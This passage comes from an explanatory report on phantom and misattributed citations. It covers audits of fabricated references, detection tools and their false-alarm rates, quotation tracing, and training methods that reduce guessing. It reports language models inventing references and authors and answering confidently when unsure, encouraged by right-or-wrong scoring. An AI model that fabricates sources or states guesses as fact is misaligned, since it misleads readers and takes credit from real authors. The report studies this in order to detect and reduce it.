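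Topaz started the audit after a journal editor questioned a reference in his own commentary. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish the text and had checked the references, but had missed a phantom the chatbot added. He also put the audit software's accuracy at 91%. If that means 91% of the flagged references really were phantoms, about 400 of the 4,406 are false alarms. The figure can't apply to all 97 million references checked, because a 9% error rate would mean more than eight million mistakes.

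Studies of computer-science conferences find higher rates. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, checked accepted papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and the computer-security conference USENIX Security. They counted references that had substantially wrong author lists or cited nonexistent works, but ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small differences in names. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three language-processing conferences, and half of the papers with hallucinated citations came from the most recent conference. *GhostCite* (2026) covers AI and security papers from 2020 to 2025, and Tay summarises its results.

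| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Increase in titles that can't be found | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Individually identified phantoms | 1 in 277 papers, early 2026 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | About 1 in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two, 2025 |
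| Sakai and colleagues | References to nonexistent works | Nearly 300 papers, 2024 and 2025 |
| *GhostCite* | Invalid or fabricated citations | 1.07% of 56,381 papers, 2020 to 2025 |

### Why the rates differ

Some of these figures are percentages of references, and others are percentages of papers. A paper has dozens of references, so a small share of bad references can affect a large share of papers.

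Even after allowing for this, the estimates from the two biomedical studies differ. Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 phantom references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's group found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tay. The first estimate is about 27 times the second, although both studies used the same archive at about the same time.

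One likely reason is that Topaz's group checked only 97 million of 125 million references. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article points out that the audit excluded references without a working identifier, and argues that the most blatant phantoms are probably among them. A phantom has no identifier, so it could enter the audit only if someone had attached another work's identifier to it. The same reader found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for reference lists that credit "Doe J" and "Smith J" with the same work.

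Counts also depend on how a bad reference is defined. GPTZero listed 100 phantoms in 51 of 4,841 NeurIPS papers, or about 1%, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two bad references in about 5%. Zhao and colleagues check only the title, but Russinovich and colleagues also include real papers with the wrong authors, so only they would count a real title credited to John Smith and Jane Doe. *Testing Our Foundations* gives a real example, a conference paper cited with its correct title and venue but entirely different authors.

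The software that extracts references can also create phantoms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* used references extracted from the PDFs of 50 survey papers about language models, and reported that 17% couldn't be found. When its author, H. Kemal İlter, checked the original bibliography files, 208 of the 939 supposed phantoms didn't match any reference in them. Most of the rest led to the cited work, and none was fabricated. İlter then found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), all of which the first version had missed. This problem affects Zhao and colleagues less, because they subtract the earlier baseline, which cancels out errors that software makes at a constant rate.

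Zhao and colleagues' method has a different weakness in that it can miss frequently cited phantoms. In the final step, they count a title as real if it has a [CITATION] record with at least three citations, or if at least three records in Google Scholar mention it. They chose this rule to avoid counting genuine but obscure works as phantoms, but the Van der Geer article would easily pass, and so would Williamson's, with its 43 citations. They also tried a threshold of two citations, which lets even more phantoms through.

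The estimate therefore misses the most widely copied phantoms, and a phantom can drop out of the count once enough people copy it. Zhao and colleagues separately counted the references that Google Scholar lists only because other papers mention them. Their number has risen steeply since 2024. Some are real works, but the timing suggests that many of the new ones are phantoms.

### From manuscript to published paper

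Few people check whether the works in a reference list exist. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, phantom references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts. But they estimate that 78.8% of phantom references get past moderation. Moderators don't systematically check references and often judge a manuscript by its title and abstract, so this figure doesn't measure how many phantom references they would catch if they checked.

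Peer review doesn't remove many of the rest. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, compared them with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the phantoms remained in the published versions. The comparison includes only accepted papers, so if reviewers rejected others because of their references, the share of phantoms that get through peer review is lower.

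Most affected papers have only a few phantom references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. An editor who looks for obviously fake reference lists will therefore miss most of the affected papers.

Publishers also rarely correct the papers afterwards. When Topaz's group did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with phantoms. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract every such paper. Topaz prefers corrections when a paper has one or two phantoms that don't affect its conclusions. That is the more proportionate response if the author made the same mistake Topaz did. Retracting or correcting a paper doesn't remove the phantom from other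 papers that have copied it.

### How far copying can spread a phantom

The misprint model described earlier gives a rough idea of how far people could spread a phantom citation without language models. If a share R = 0.2 of citers consult the original paper and new misprints are rare, each one eventually appears about 1/R = 5 times.

People who look up a misprinted reference find the real paper and can cite it correctly. People who look up a phantom find no paper, so they may drop the reference. But they may also find a [CITATION] record and cite the phantom anyway. Let s be the share of those who do so, and let b be the average number of later authors who come across the phantom in a given paper and want to cite it. Each appearance then leads to b(1 − R + Rs) further ones. As long as that number is below 1, the expected total is:

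appearances = 1 / [1 − b(1 − R + Rs)]

The table shows the result when R is 0.2.

| Later authors who want to cite it (b) | All who look for it drop it (s = 0) | Half cite it anyway (s = 0.5) | All cite it anyway (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

The misprint model corresponds to the top left. For most phantoms b is probably well below 1, because nobody can discover the work by browsing a journal or hearing its authors give a talk. Misleading records make little difference to a phantom that few people come across, but they can greatly extend the spread of one that is already popular, as may have happened with Williamson's.

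These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured b or s and the estimate of R comes from famous physics papers. But copying without checking is common. Tay reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they copied and pasted references in BibTeX, a standard format, without checking them.

A reference to a nonexistent work spreads less easily when people want to read the work. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list, written with AI, that credited invented novels to real authors such as Isabel Allende. Anybody who tried to buy one of these novels would soon have discovered that it didn't exist, but someone who only wants to cite a work can use the reference without needing the text.

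### A loop between people, web pages and models

Tay compares the spread of phantoms to *citogenesis*, the webcomic xkcd's word for what happens when a published source repeats a Wikipedia error and Wikipedia editors then cite that source as proof. Similarly, a model can generate a phantom, an author can cite it in a published paper, and another model can find that citation and recommend the phantom to another author.

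Some steps in this loop have better evidence than others. Unmatched references rose after 2022 and are more common in papers that look AI-written, which is good evidence that phantom references get from models into papers. Google Scholar certainly creates records for some of them. The evidence that chatbots treat a citing page as proof that the cited work exists comes from only a few of Tay's conversations.

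The last step, in which future models learn today's phantom citations, is the least certain. Zhao and colleagues warn that this will happen because developers train models on the same open-access papers, but they don't test it. Tay's doubt about whether models learn such rare errors applies here too, although search can turn up even rare errors.

### Copied by people or generated again?

Citing the same nonexistent work is weaker evidence that one paper copied from another than sharing the same misprint, because two researchers who ask the same language model similar questions can get the same made-up citation without having seen each other's papers.

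The same is true of invented people. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* on supposed researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. If models often produce such names, two papers that cite a Marcus Chen may have nothing else in common.

Arbitrary details, such as volume and page numbers, are more informative. Authors who copy a reference usually keep these numbers, while a model that generates it again may keep the title and change them. The two versions of Williamson's phantom share a title but have different journals, years and pages, so neither is a simple copy of the other. An exact match is harder to interpret, since a model may repeat its most probable page numbers or find the reference through a search.

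Researchers could test repeated generation by using models whose training ended before a phantom first appeared. They would switch off search and ask each model several hundred times for papers on the subject. A model that produced the phantom couldn't have learned it from the papers that cite it. The share of answers with the same volume and pages would show how often independent users might get identical references.

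Researchers could look for copying by checking whether papers that cite the same nonexistent work also cite one another, as Liang and Zhong did for double misprints. They could also compare the rest of the reference lists, because someone who copies one entry often copies nearby entries too. Both tests need reliable publication dates, and both can give misleading results if a model also recommended the nearby references.

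Drafts and chat logs would be the most direct evidence of where a phantom first appeared, if authors were willing to share them. It could have appeared in a model's answer, in a reference imported from elsewhere or, as with Topaz's commentary, during a final polish of a text whose references the author had already checked.

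## Detecting false attribution

The same wrong page number in dozens of papers is evidence that their authors copied the reference, but when several language models name the same paper, that is usually evidence that the paper exists. Naser found that 16.5% of the titles that only one of the ten models produced matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those from two models and 95.6% of those from three or more. Similarly, when one model received the same request three times, 28.6% of the references that appeared only once matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

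Elsewhere, Naser's paper gives 91.8% for three models. The two figures are consistent if 91.8% covers titles from exactly three models, because the rate rises to 97% for five or more.

Repetition points to a common source, both for misprints in human citations and for references a model produces. We already know a misprint is wrong, so its common source must be wrong too. When a model repeats a reference, the common source is usually the real paper, which many pages in the training text mention. Invented titles have no such source, so they tend to vary.

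A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model names the right author with probability p and otherwise picks one of m equally likely wrong authors. If n independent answers agree, the probability that they are right is:

p^n / [p^n + (1 − p)^n / m^(n − 1)]

The table shows the result for a model that is right only 20% of the time.

| Wrong answers available | One answer | Two agree | Three agree |
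|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally likely names | 20% | 86% | 99% |
| One popular name | 20% | 6% | 2% |

### When agreement misleads

The second row describes a popular misquotation. If models have learned to credit Einstein with the line about insanity, polling more of them will produce the same wrong answer and make it look more certain. The same is true of any inherited error common enough to be a model's most probable answer.

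The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the models learned from the same text. Naser measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of titles both gave by the number that at least one gave. For most pairs the result was between 0.15 and 0.25, but for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano it was 0.54. Agreement between those two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies. Models that search the web can also agree because they found the same page, such as one of the papers that cite the nonexistent article credited to Ben Williamson.

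Naser's figures probably exaggerate the benefit of agreement. If one model slightly garbles the title of a real paper, its version counts as a separate title given by only one model, and may not match anything. The figures also don't measure whether the credited authors are correct, because a correct title and year are enough for a match. A paper would pass even if three models all credited it to the wrong people.

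### Asking several times who wrote it

A user can also test a single suspicious title by asking the model for its authors. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model who wrote the work, three times, each time in a new conversation.
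2. Have the model estimate how much each pair of author lists overlaps, from 0 to 100%.
3. Average the estimates. A low average suggests that the work doesn't exist.

The conversations have to be separate because a model tends to repeat the names it has just given. Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024) report in *This Reference Does Not Exist* that models invent different authors for a nonexistent reference in separate sessions but repeat the same ones within a session.

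For one of the titles, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model repeatedly answered that the paper existed but gave three completely different lists of authors.

Agrawal and colleagues had six models each suggest 1,000 titles on computer-science topics and counted a title as real if Bing found an exact match. When four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles. Asking it for the authors distinguished real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking whether the paper existed did about as well, at 0.887. Asking for authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods worked best for every model, but neither method worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model.

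These models are long out of date, but the method's failures are still informative. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also named John Tukey in two of three answers about an invented title on exploratory data analysis, the subject of Tukey's best-known book. If a title strongly suggests one author, the model can give the same name every time without having memorized anything about the work. The method can also wrongly reject a real paper if the model has memorized the title but not who wrote it.

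Agrawal and colleagues tested whether titles were real, not whether references named the right people. To look for misattribution, a user could ask the model who wrote the paper and compare its answers with the names in the reference. This might have exposed the five unrelated surnames that GPT-4.1 attached to a paper on self-supervised learning. But models often don't know who wrote a real paper, so a mismatch would frequently mean only that the model had guessed differently the second time.

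Other methods also compare repeated answers. Naser's later test repeats the whole request instead of asking about one title. *SelfCheckGPT*, an earlier method that inspired Agrawal and colleagues, checks several versions of a longer answer for contradictions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that it scored above 93% at finding false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3. That score rises when errors are common in the test, so it doesn't mean that 93% of warnings would be correct elsewhere. All of these methods rely on answers being unstable, so they can find guesses but not errors that the model has learned well.

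### Judging a reference by its wording

References that models get wrong look slightly different from correct ones. Naser trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, on 27 features of each reference, such as the length of the title and the number of authors. References labelled as hallucinated listed an average of 1.81 authors, compared with 2.07 for the others, and 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the others. The year was the best single clue, because the hallucinated references tended to have more recent dates.

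The best classifier had an AUC of 0.876. To find out whether it would work on a new model, Naser trained it on nine of the ten models and tested it on the tenth. The average AUC fell to 0.834, with a low of 0.672 for Kimi-K2.5 and a high of 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

These scores are hard to interpret because more than half of the references Naser labelled as hallucinated were probably to real works. The classifier therefore learned to recognise references that a database search had failed to confirm, whether or not they were false. It may also perform worse on published papers, because a journal's style rules often determine how many authors a reference lists and whether it uses "et al."

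A classifier like this is particularly bad at finding misattribution. A real title followed by five common surnames looks normal, and nothing in the text shows that those people didn't write the paper. Recognizing the names doesn't help either, because Byun and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes credited a real paper to researchers who had written only other papers on the subject.

Naser suggests using the classifier to choose which references to look up, and estimates that this would save 40–60% of database searches. But Russinovich and colleagues checked the papers from one conference for about four cents each, so skipping half of the searches would save very little money and let some false references through.

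Developers can also look for signs of error inside the model, as Chen and colleagues did with the probes described earlier. This requires access to the model's weights, and a journal editor seldom knows which model, if any, wrote a reference.

### Looking the work up

The most direct check is to find the work and compare its details with the reference. RefChecker, the program that Russinovich and colleagues built for their study, starts by searching five databases. Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, the program's documentation, describes the next steps:

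1. The program selects references that it can't find, those with a link or identifier that leads to a different paper, and those with fewer than 60% of the listed authors in the database record.
2. A language model searches the web for a page devoted to the work. A mention in another paper's reference list doesn't count.
3. If the model finds such a page, the program compares the title, authors and year again before giving a verdict.

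The rule about reference lists protects against phantoms that other papers already cite. ChatGPT had no such rule when it accepted a page's citation of a phantom as proof that the work existed.

Several kinds of author error don't trigger the 60% rule. It applies only to references with at least three authors, so it wouldn't catch *Adam* being credited to Kingma and Welling. In a list of five names, two could be wrong. The rule covers only the names listed, so missing authors make no difference. *Testing Our Foundations* gives the example of a six-author brain-imaging paper cited without its second and third authors. The four remaining names are correct, so the reference would pass. RefChecker still reports smaller differences as ordinary errors, but it doesn't investigate them as possible fabrications.

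CiteAudit, by Shi and colleagues, also works in stages. A model reads the references from the PDF, and the program compares each one with references it has already verified. If it finds no close match, it searches the web and finally Google Scholar and publishers' pages. Another model then compares the results with the reference. It requires the title to match word for word, but rejects a reference because of its authors only if the surnames barely overlap or several have clearly been replaced. CiteAudit is free for up to 500 references a day, according to The Decoder.

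The program saves time by keeping a store of verified references. It converts each reference into a list of numbers and accepts a new one without further checks if its similarity to a stored one is above 0.92. Two references that differ only in one surname could be more similar than that, so a correct entry for *Adam* might lead the program to accept one that wrongly credits Welling.

### Can comparing authors expose a false reference?

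*Hallucination Detector* (2026) identifies mismatched authors as the decisive sign of a false reference, and notes that the developers of another tool, CheckIfExist, independently reached the same conclusion. The paper tested its program on the 100 NeurIPS references that GPTZero had flagged. The program classified 66 as probably invented and 28 as partly wrong, almost the same as the 66 and 27 that Ansari counted by hand. The similar totals don't show that the program and Ansari agreed on individual references. Because GPTZero had already flagged every reference in the set, the test also can't show how often the program would wrongly flag real ones.

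Comparing authors worked much less well in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. H. Kemal İlter found nine references that combined parts of real works with invented authors, and automatic comparison flagged only two. In five cases the title had changed so much that the search missed the real work, so there was no author list to compare. The other two kept enough of the real authors to look like different versions of the same paper.

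A correct identifier can make a false reference look more credible. Two of the nine had the correct preprint number for the paper they distorted. One cited Self-Refine, a method for having a model improve its own answers, with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who clicked the link would have found a real paper on the right subject. İlter's automatic checks narrowed the search, but finding these references required reading them.

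None of these tools checks whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it. Zhang and Abernethy tested this in 2024 on 250 pairs of statements and references. Given the title, abstract and a few excerpts, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 84% of the unsupported statements but only 63% of the fully supported ones. It was often too strict, and marked down one statement about a chemical reaction because the source didn't mention copper, which the statement gave only as an example. Newer models may do better, but the tools would still need the text of the cited work, which they don't need for checking a name.

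### How often the tools are wrong

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had found 33 of these references to be faulty. Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit and several competitors on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, including 467 false ones. The table combines results from the two tests.

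| Tool | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit (Shi and colleagues) | 444 of 467 | 149 of 2,889 | 75% |
| GPTZero (Shi and colleagues) | 338 of 467 | 1,358 of 2,889 | 20% |
| RefChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist (Badalova and Mayr) | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Hallucinator (Badalova and Mayr) | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 51% |
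| HalluCiteChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 47% |
| HalRef (Badalova and Mayr) | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 31% |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the real ones. HalRef did no better than a program that flagged everything, which would have been right 32% of the time. HalRef's developer designed it for papers in one conference's format, so this may not have been a fair test.

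Three documents are too few to give reliable error rates. Badalova and Mayr also don't specify which of RefChecker's labels they counted as a flag. RefChecker distinguishes between warnings, errors and probable fabrications, and its share of false alarms would be lower if only probable fabrications counted.

CiteAudit's results come from a much larger test, but its own developers ran it and decided which references were false. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in their artificial test set but 1,379 of the 2,889 real references from manuscripts, even though the developers describe the tool's competitors as performing consistently on both. The real references in the artificial set came from clean, official records, whereas those in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing details and inconsistent formats. A tool's false-alarm rate on tidy references may therefore be a poor guide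 to its rate in practice.

Checking more details also creates more chances for a false alarm. CiteAudit accepts a reference only if its title, authors, link, venue and year all pass. If a real reference had a 99% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would fail at least one about 5% of the time.

Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that simple tools can produce false positives because authors write references in many ways and often leave out the DOI. Variant names also cause false positives. A sample report in RefChecker's documentation lists a first-author error because a paper cited "Minh-Thang Luong" and the database had "Thang Luong", the same person.

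### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

If false references are rare, even an accurate tool will flag more real references than false ones. Suppose 0.5% of references are false, and a tool catches 90% of the false ones (its sensitivity) and accepts 95% of the real ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 references, 50 are false and 9,950 are real. The tool flags 45 of the false ones and about 498 of the real ones, so only 45 of its 543 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

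In general, if r is the share of references that are false, the share of flags that are correct is:

(r × sensitivity) / [r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)]

CiteAudit's rates on real manuscripts were close to the ones in this example. Three quarters of its flags were correct in that test because 14% of the references were false. If 0.5% were false, about 8% of its flags would be correct. That share would be less than 3% at the 0.14% rate İlter found in survey papers about language models, and about 26% at the 1.91% rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for SSRN.

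With a specificity of 95%, a paper whose 50 references are all real would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one flag, if the errors were independent. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject almost all such papers.

*Testing Our Foundations* used software to compare the authors in 39,620 references with the records of the publisher, ACM. The software flagged 1,278 references, but it had matched 450 of them to the wrong work. People checked the remaining 828 by hand and found 225 with errors in the author list, most often missing names. Another 229 were correct as printed but wrong in ACM's data, and 188 were acceptable variants. The researchers then searched by hand for the 225 and for another 239 references whose titles they hadn't found. Of these 464 references, 30 (about 6%) contained fabricated details.

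A second check can make flags much more reliable. In the illustrative example, an independent check with the same accuracy would again flag about 40 of the 45 false references but only 25 of the 498 real ones, so 62% of the references flagged twice would be false. Two tools that search the same databases aren't independent. If those databases don't contain a doctoral thesis, both tools will flag it. A useful second check has to use a different source, such as a university library's catalogue or the author's own website.

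It also helps if a tool separates references it searched for and couldn't find from those it couldn't check because a database didn't respond. İlter warns that treating both as possible fabrications will lead to accusations against people who cited real works.

### Tracing a quotation

Publishers register most of the papers they publish, but nobody registers sayings. If a quotation comes with a title and page number, a reader can open the work and look. If it comes only with a name, failing to find it proves little, because the person might have said it in a lost letter or an unrecorded speech. Researchers therefore look for the earliest known appearance of the saying, usually in digitised newspapers and books:

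1. They search for short, distinctive phrases instead of the full sentence, because the wording often changes as people repeat a saying.
2. They put the matches in order of date and look at a scan of the earliest ones. This step matters because databases sometimes give a whole run of a magazine the date of its first volume.
3. They note whom each early version credits and follow up any source that it names.
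4. They search the supposed author's books, letters and speeches, and accounts by people who knew them.
5. They search again when more archives become available, since an older version may turn up.

A saying is at least as old as its earliest known appearance, but it could be much older. Einstein died in 1955, and the earliest known versions of the line about insanity date from the early 1980s. This doesn't prove that he never said it, but people had been collecting and publishing his remarks for decades, so somebody would probably have printed it sooner if he had.

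Researchers can be more certain when they find the true author's text. For example, Laurel Thatcher Ulrich's line about well-behaved women appears in her original article, so researchers don't need to search Marilyn Monroe's interviews for it. An earlier appearance can also rule someone out as the originator even if the true author is unknown, as with George Burns and the joke about faking honesty.

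Checking a quotation against a published collection is quick, but the collection may repeat a popular misattribution. Counting the web pages that credit each person is worse, since a popular misattribution may appear on far more pages than its correction. A language model can help by suggesting other wordings to search for or by finding scans. Its answer about who said something is useful as evidence only if it leads to a dated source that a person can open.

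Asking a model the same question in several new conversations can still expose a guess. If it credits an obscure line to Mark Twain, then Oscar Wilde, then Dorothy Parker, the attribution is probably a guess. If it names Twain every time, it may have learned the right answer, learned a popular error, or made the same guess each time because Twain was the most likely name.

### Choosing a check for each kind of error

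No single check covers all of these errors, and a method that works well for one can make another look correct.

| Error | A check that usually finds it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in a name | Comparing every name with the original paper | Lenient name matching |
| Copied slip | Comparing every name with the original paper | Looking at how other papers cite the work |
| Inherited error | Opening the original work | Asking several models |
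| Real title with substituted authors | Finding the title and comparing the authors | Checking only that the title exists |
| Conflated reference | Comparing all the details with one record | Checking each detail separately |
| Newly invented phantom | Searching databases, or repeating the request | Judging whether the reference looks plausible |
| Phantom that other papers cite | Looking for a page devoted to the work | Counting citations |
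| Popular misquotation | Tracing the earliest known appearance | Asking several models, or counting web pages |
| Quotation credited by guesswork | Asking again in new conversations | Considering whether the line suits the person |

Inherited errors are the hardest to find automatically because the record a tool uses to check the reference may contain the same error. İlter found a survey paper that credited "Jo, A." with a 2023 *Nature* feature written by Chris Stokel-Walker and Richard Van Noorden and illustrated by Pawel Jońca. İlter suspects that software collected the illustrator's name from the web page and stored part of it as the author's. A tool that compared the reference with that record would find a match, but a reader who opened the article would see who wrote it.

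## Training models not to credit the wrong author

Checking tools find a wrong name only after a model has written it. Developers can also try to prevent the error, and what works depends on its cause. Training can teach a model to leave out a name it would otherwise guess, but is much less effective at correcting a false credit the model has learned from thousands of pages. For references, the most reliable approach so far is to have a program, rather than the model, write the names.

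### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. If a model has a probability p of naming the right author, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average even when p is only 1%.

The paper examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine mark answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with made-up facts. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, so the tests encourage guessing even if developers also run a separate test for false statements.

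The paper's remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To get a model to answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should therefore be:

k = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1, a model that has a 20% chance of naming the right author loses an average of 0.6 points by guessing. A model with an 80% chance gains 0.6 points, but would lose 1 point if the penalty were 9.

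The paper also recommends stating the threshold in each question. The same model could then guess freely in a pub quiz and be cautious when compiling a bibliography.

Author lists are more complicated, because a model can get part of the answer right. If it assigns 95% probability to the first author and 30% to the others, the best answer is the first author's name followed by "et al." A test that requires the complete list would mark this answer wrong, just as it would five invented surnames.

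The main score in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch has a similar problem, because it treats a missing detail and an invented one as equally bad. GPT-5 got 81.4% of the details right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80.4%. But GPT-5 invented details most often (2.2%), while Claude left them out most often (13.8%). A heavy enough penalty for inventions could put Claude ahead.

### What abstention costs

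A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will also withhold some right answers. Suppose a model's confidence is accurate and we ask it who wrote 100 papers. It is 95% sure of its answer for 40 of them, 60% sure for 30, and 20% sure for the other 30.

| Confidence required | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
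| 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 6 |
| 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 24 |

The 50% threshold prevents 24 wrong answers and loses only 6 right ones. Raising it to 75% prevents another 12 wrong answers but loses 18 more right ones. The higher threshold may be worthwhile for a reference list, where a wrong name takes credit from somebody, but not for a first search for relevant papers.

In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer. It got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It made about a third as many errors with almost as many right answers, but would rank lower on a test that counts only right answers. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate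 the effect of declining to answer.

Other researchers have changed only the reward a model gets during training. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This reduced false answers by 28.9% compared with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and it helped whether or not the model was given retrieved documents.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state its confidence, q, with every answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

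y − (y − q)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it. In the experiments, this reward made the stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the number of right answers.

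This method doesn't withhold anything, and a published reference has no place for a percentage, so somebody still has to decide what to do with an author's name that has a confidence of 40%. A program could remove such names or look them up. Both experiments used small models, so they are evidence that the reward affects how often a model guesses, but not evidence of how often the leading models guess now.

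### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports November 2026 results for a Google model that had not yet been released. Its hallucination rate of 4.2% was the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

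The 4.2% may be the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, which is how Artificial Analysis defined the hallucination rate when it introduced the test. If that definition still applies and the model got 45% right, it gave wrong answers to about 2.3% of the questions and left nearly 53% without a full answer, so it was right about 95% of the time when it did answer. By the same measure, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's was 33%. The questions were different, but such a large gap suggests that models can now decline to answer far more reliably than in 2025.

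According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, AA-Omniscience is also one of nine tests in the company's main index, on which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ranks first. A model's place in a prominent ranking now depends partly on a test that penalises wrong answers, which is close to what *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommended.

Newer models aren't always more cautious. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations* defines the net score for an earlier Mythos model as right answers minus wrong ones, so the extra answers were wrong slightly more often than right. A test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

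In July, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If the model had some internal sign of its uncertainty, better training might get it to act on it. All of these results are for general facts, not authorship, and the Anthropic models predate Fable 5.2. We also can't infer from them how often another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, would name the wrong author.

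Letting a model search reduces errors, but right-or-wrong scoring still favours making up an answer when the search finds nothing. A model may also skip the search. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 wrote 49 references without searching, 48 of them to popular papers. It got 85.1% of the details right, compared with 91.7% for all popular papers. It probably didn't search because the papers seemed familiar, but searching would have been more reliable than its memory.

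How well a model searches also matters. The three models in that test were about equally accurate on popular papers. But for papers from 2025 and 2026, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the details right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tests without search can't show whether their successors still differ this much.

### Connecting facts to their sources

*Source-aware training* is meant to add the record of sources that ordinary pretraining lacks. Developers first attach an identifier to every training document, so that the model learns to associate the document's text with its identifier. They then train the model on questions paired with an answer and the identifier of a document that supports it.

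Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small model could learn to name the document its information came from in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using biographies of invented people. The model learned to name the right document without becoming much worse at predicting text. Training it on varied versions of the documents was important for learning to do this.

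Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real documents in *CitePretrain*, including Wikipedia articles and preprints. They found that attaching an identifier to a document helped models recall its exact wording but not facts that were paraphrased or combined. So they also trained models on generated questions that went from source to fact and from fact to source. This improved citation precision by up to 30.2% in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Adding more questions continued to help, even when they contained 16 times as much text as the original documents.

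Training in both directions matters because a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model trained on sentences like "Kingma and Ba wrote *Adam*" may therefore be better at completing that sentence than at naming the authors when given the title.

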